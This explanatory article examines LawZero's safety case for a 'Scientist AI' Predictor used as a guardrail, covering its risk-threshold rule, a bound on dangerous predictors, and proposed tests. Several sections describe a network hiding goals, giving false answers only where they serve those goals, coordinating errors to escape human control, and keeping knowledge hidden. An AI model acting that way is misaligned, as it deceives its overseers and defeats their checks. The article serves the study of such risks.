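| Risk if the system abstains | Risk if it answers | Difference in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 3.0 | Withheld |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6 | Released |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 2.3 | Withheld |
| 30% | 75% | 1.9 | Released |

The answer in the last row adds 45 percentage points to the risk and still passes, while the answer in the third row adds less than a hundredth of a point and fails. Designers who use this rule in dangerous situations would be wise to limit the absolute risk too.

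Withholding an answer can also reveal information. Suppose someone submits a hundred recipes for a toxin. If the system reports a 1% chance of success for 99 of them and withholds its answer on the other one, the user can infer which recipe to try. An accurate Predictor would predict this, but it would then rate abstaining as almost as risky as answering, which would shrink the difference that the rule measures. Refusing all questions about toxins would be safer.

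The rule assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice, but giving no answer may be worse than giving an uncertain one, such as when a hospital asks whether the water is safe for dialysis. The researchers say that such cases need a separate analysis and that an agent needs a safe default action.

Small increases can add up, as with the exploding slot machine. If each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to the log-odds, together they could raise a risk of 0.1% to about 96%. The researchers therefore set a second threshold, A_safe, for the whole period of use. They suggest dividing it among the answers, but this works only if someone can show how the separate increases combine. Until someone does, the claim that even a perfect posterior would stay below A_safe is an extra assumption.

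### A bound made of two unknown numbers

The main theorem is about dangerous predictors, defined as those that, when used with their guardrail, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than A_safe compared with a system that always abstains. The probabilities come from the exact posterior.

Training starts with a random network and reduces its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the posterior. The researchers divide all possible predictors into bands with similar losses and define two quantities:

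- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band.

The theorem then states that

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

With invented numbers, it works like this:

| Loss band | Dangerous before training, per billion | Factor from training | Dangerous after training, per billion | Share of training runs in this band |
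|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10% |
| Medium | 1 | 50 | 50 | 30% |
| Low | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 60% |

Here R_shell is 2 in a billion and C_bad is 100, so the bound is 200 in a billion. The actual probability is 46 in a billion, which is the average of the fourth column weighted by the last column. It can never exceed the bound, because the bound multiplies the worst share by the worst factor, even if they come from different bands.

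The proof is a few lines long, and the researchers say it is just algebra once one accepts that C_bad exists. Whether the result is reassuring depends entirely on the values of R_shell and C_bad. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad a million, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing. A stricter A_safe doesn't necessarily help, because more predictors then count as dangerous and R_shell may rise.

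The bound applies at every step of training, so it also covers a network that has not finished learning. The researchers offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior and is then as safe as the posterior. But this result doesn't establish how safe any network that people can actually train is.

The wider argument also depends on a neutral prior and on data that nobody has selected to cause harm. Training has to include enough of the questions used in the guardrail, because otherwise a predictor could have a low loss and still answer them wrongly.

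### Twenty errors or one

The researchers argue that R_shell is small because serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. For an AI to escape human control, for example, the guardrail would have to underestimate the risk repeatedly and in a consistent way. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical replies to each. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence.

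A smaller made-up case makes the argument easier to examine. If a plan requires 20 errors, each with an independent probability of 0.1, the probability of all 20 is

0.1²⁰ = 10^−20.

The researchers also give a geometric version of the argument. Suppose a predictor answers 1,000 questions, and its errors form a vector with one coordinate per question. If every direction is equally likely, 20 particular questions account for 2% of the squared error on average. Suppose the plan succeeds only if they account for at least 10%. Under the researchers' formula, the probability of this is below 5 × 10^−19. They expect the factor by which training multiplies this probability to depend on the number of errors the plan needs, here 20, rather than the total number of questions. If training multiplied the probability by e (about 2.7) for each of the 20, the result would still be below one in a billion.

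But errors in neural networks are rarely independent. Suppose one internal feature makes the Predictor treat anything described as "routine maintenance" as harmless, and all 20 steps of the plan fit this description. A single fault then causes all 20 errors. If one network in a thousand has this feature, the probability of all 20 errors is at least 10^−3, 17 orders of magnitude higher than 10^−20.

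Such features are hard to avoid, because a network that shares nothing between questions can't generalise. The argument for the Predictor's accuracy even relies on this sharing, since it assumes that one underlying fact will explain many observations. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the advantage can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. They expect training to penalise systematic errors on safety questions, but a fault may hardly change the average loss if only 20 of a million training questions reveal it.

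The researchers acknowledge that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. Nobody has published a measurement of either in a trained system. R_shell is particularly hard to compute because it concerns random networks with the same loss as trained ones, which are so rare that researchers can't find enough to examine by generating networks at random.

### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

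An inner optimizer is a process inside a trained network that pursues a goal of its own. Training for accuracy might produce one by accident, perhaps because the ability to plan helps a network predict people's plans. The network could then keep its loss low by answering honestly almost always, and give false answers only where they serve the optimizer's goal.

The researchers reply that the bound applies whatever causes the errors, because a harmful inner optimizer still has to produce a coordinated pattern of them. They add that training never rewards harm, and that long-term plans are harder because the Predictor keeps no memory between questions.

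This doesn't show that inner optimizers are rare. Random networks presumably don't contain any, so R_shell is weak evidence about what training might build. If training builds them because they improve accuracy, C_bad could be enormous. The lack of memory is also only a partial safeguard, because every question goes to the same network. A fixed rule, such as underestimating any risk after 2028, can coordinate thousands of answers without memory.

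A forum commenter on the 2025 plan, raymond d, doubts that the line between agents and predictors is as sharp as LawZero suggests. A program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player once somebody uses its classifications to choose moves, even though the program itself hasn't changed. The 2026 paper partly accepts this. It states that a system can be an agent even if its Predictor isn't, and claims safety only for the Predictor.

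In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the related problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model's answers to reflect the information it has rather than what people would believe. Suppose a thief replaces the picture from a security camera with a recording of an empty room. A model that predicts the camera's output well may contain the information that the thief is there. But if people trained it with answers based on the picture, it may have learned to answer that the room is empty.

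Wiblin's summary of his interview with Bengio presents Scientist AI as Bengio's response to this problem. The system uses the same language for facts and reports, so people can ask about "the room is empty" separately from "the camera shows an empty room". The Explainer must also name the facts behind an answer, and these must be consistent with the Predictor's other probabilities.

This is an improvement for knowledge the system can put into words, but the researchers concede that other knowledge may stay hidden in the network. They say their guarantee doesn't require a full solution to this problem, because if a network were dangerous, either its explanations would reveal the danger or it would make the coordinated errors they expect to be rare. So if the explanations reveal nothing, the argument again depends on C_bad and R_shell.

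### Harms the safety case leaves out

LawZero states that the safety case is "not an absolute guarantee" and that it concerns only hidden goals in the Predictor. It doesn't cover misuse of an honest system or agents built on top of the Predictor, although LawZero plans to build one. The researchers also leave interactions between several predictors and attacks through carefully chosen questions to later work.

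The safety case is less useful when a single answer can do more harm, because the theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, which the Predictor makes when it has too little data or computing power. The argument works best for harm that requires many errors, but a town's main can burst after one wrong approval, and a laboratory can cause harm by making the wrong DNA once.

The posterior may also understate the hazard. Suppose nothing in the data suggests a crack in the main, so the posterior probability of a burst is 0.1%. A Predictor that reports 0.1% is honest, and under the theorem it does not count as dangerous even if the main bursts that night. The researchers say their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. People therefore have to look for missing data as well as decide what counts as harm.

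### Tests that LawZero has proposed

The researchers suggest ways to test several of their assumptions:

| Assumption | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Questions about facts get answers about facts | Compare "the main is intact" with "an engineer said the main is intact", and check that paraphrases, translations and contradictions get consistent probabilities |
| Facts play a central part in explanations | Read samples of what the Explainer proposes |
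| R_shell is small | Search for dangerous predictors among networks with nearly the same loss |
| C_bad is small | Check whether quantities that guide training, such as gradients, predict which networks with similar losses are dangerous |

Developers could run the language tests on a small model. The results of the search for dangerous predictors are harder to interpret. If it finds many, R_shell is not small, but the researchers acknowledge that finding none can't prove that R_shell is small. Even with a perfect method of recognising dangerous networks, LawZero would need to sample about three million networks at random from a band, and find them all harmless, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million in that band are dangerous.

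LawZero has not reported results from any of these tests. In July 2026, Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) called essential to training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. Be Giant's promotional article *How to keep AI in check?* says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

The 2026 argument has received little outside assessment so far. *AI Safety* (2026) supports using the Predictor as a guardrail, for instance to estimate whether a software patch would repair a weakness, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. But it treats the Predictor as one part of a system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. This is sensible given how much a single internal feature could undermine the bound. A control that works differently, such as testing the patch on an isolated copy of the service,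 is less likely to fail for the same reason as the Predictor.
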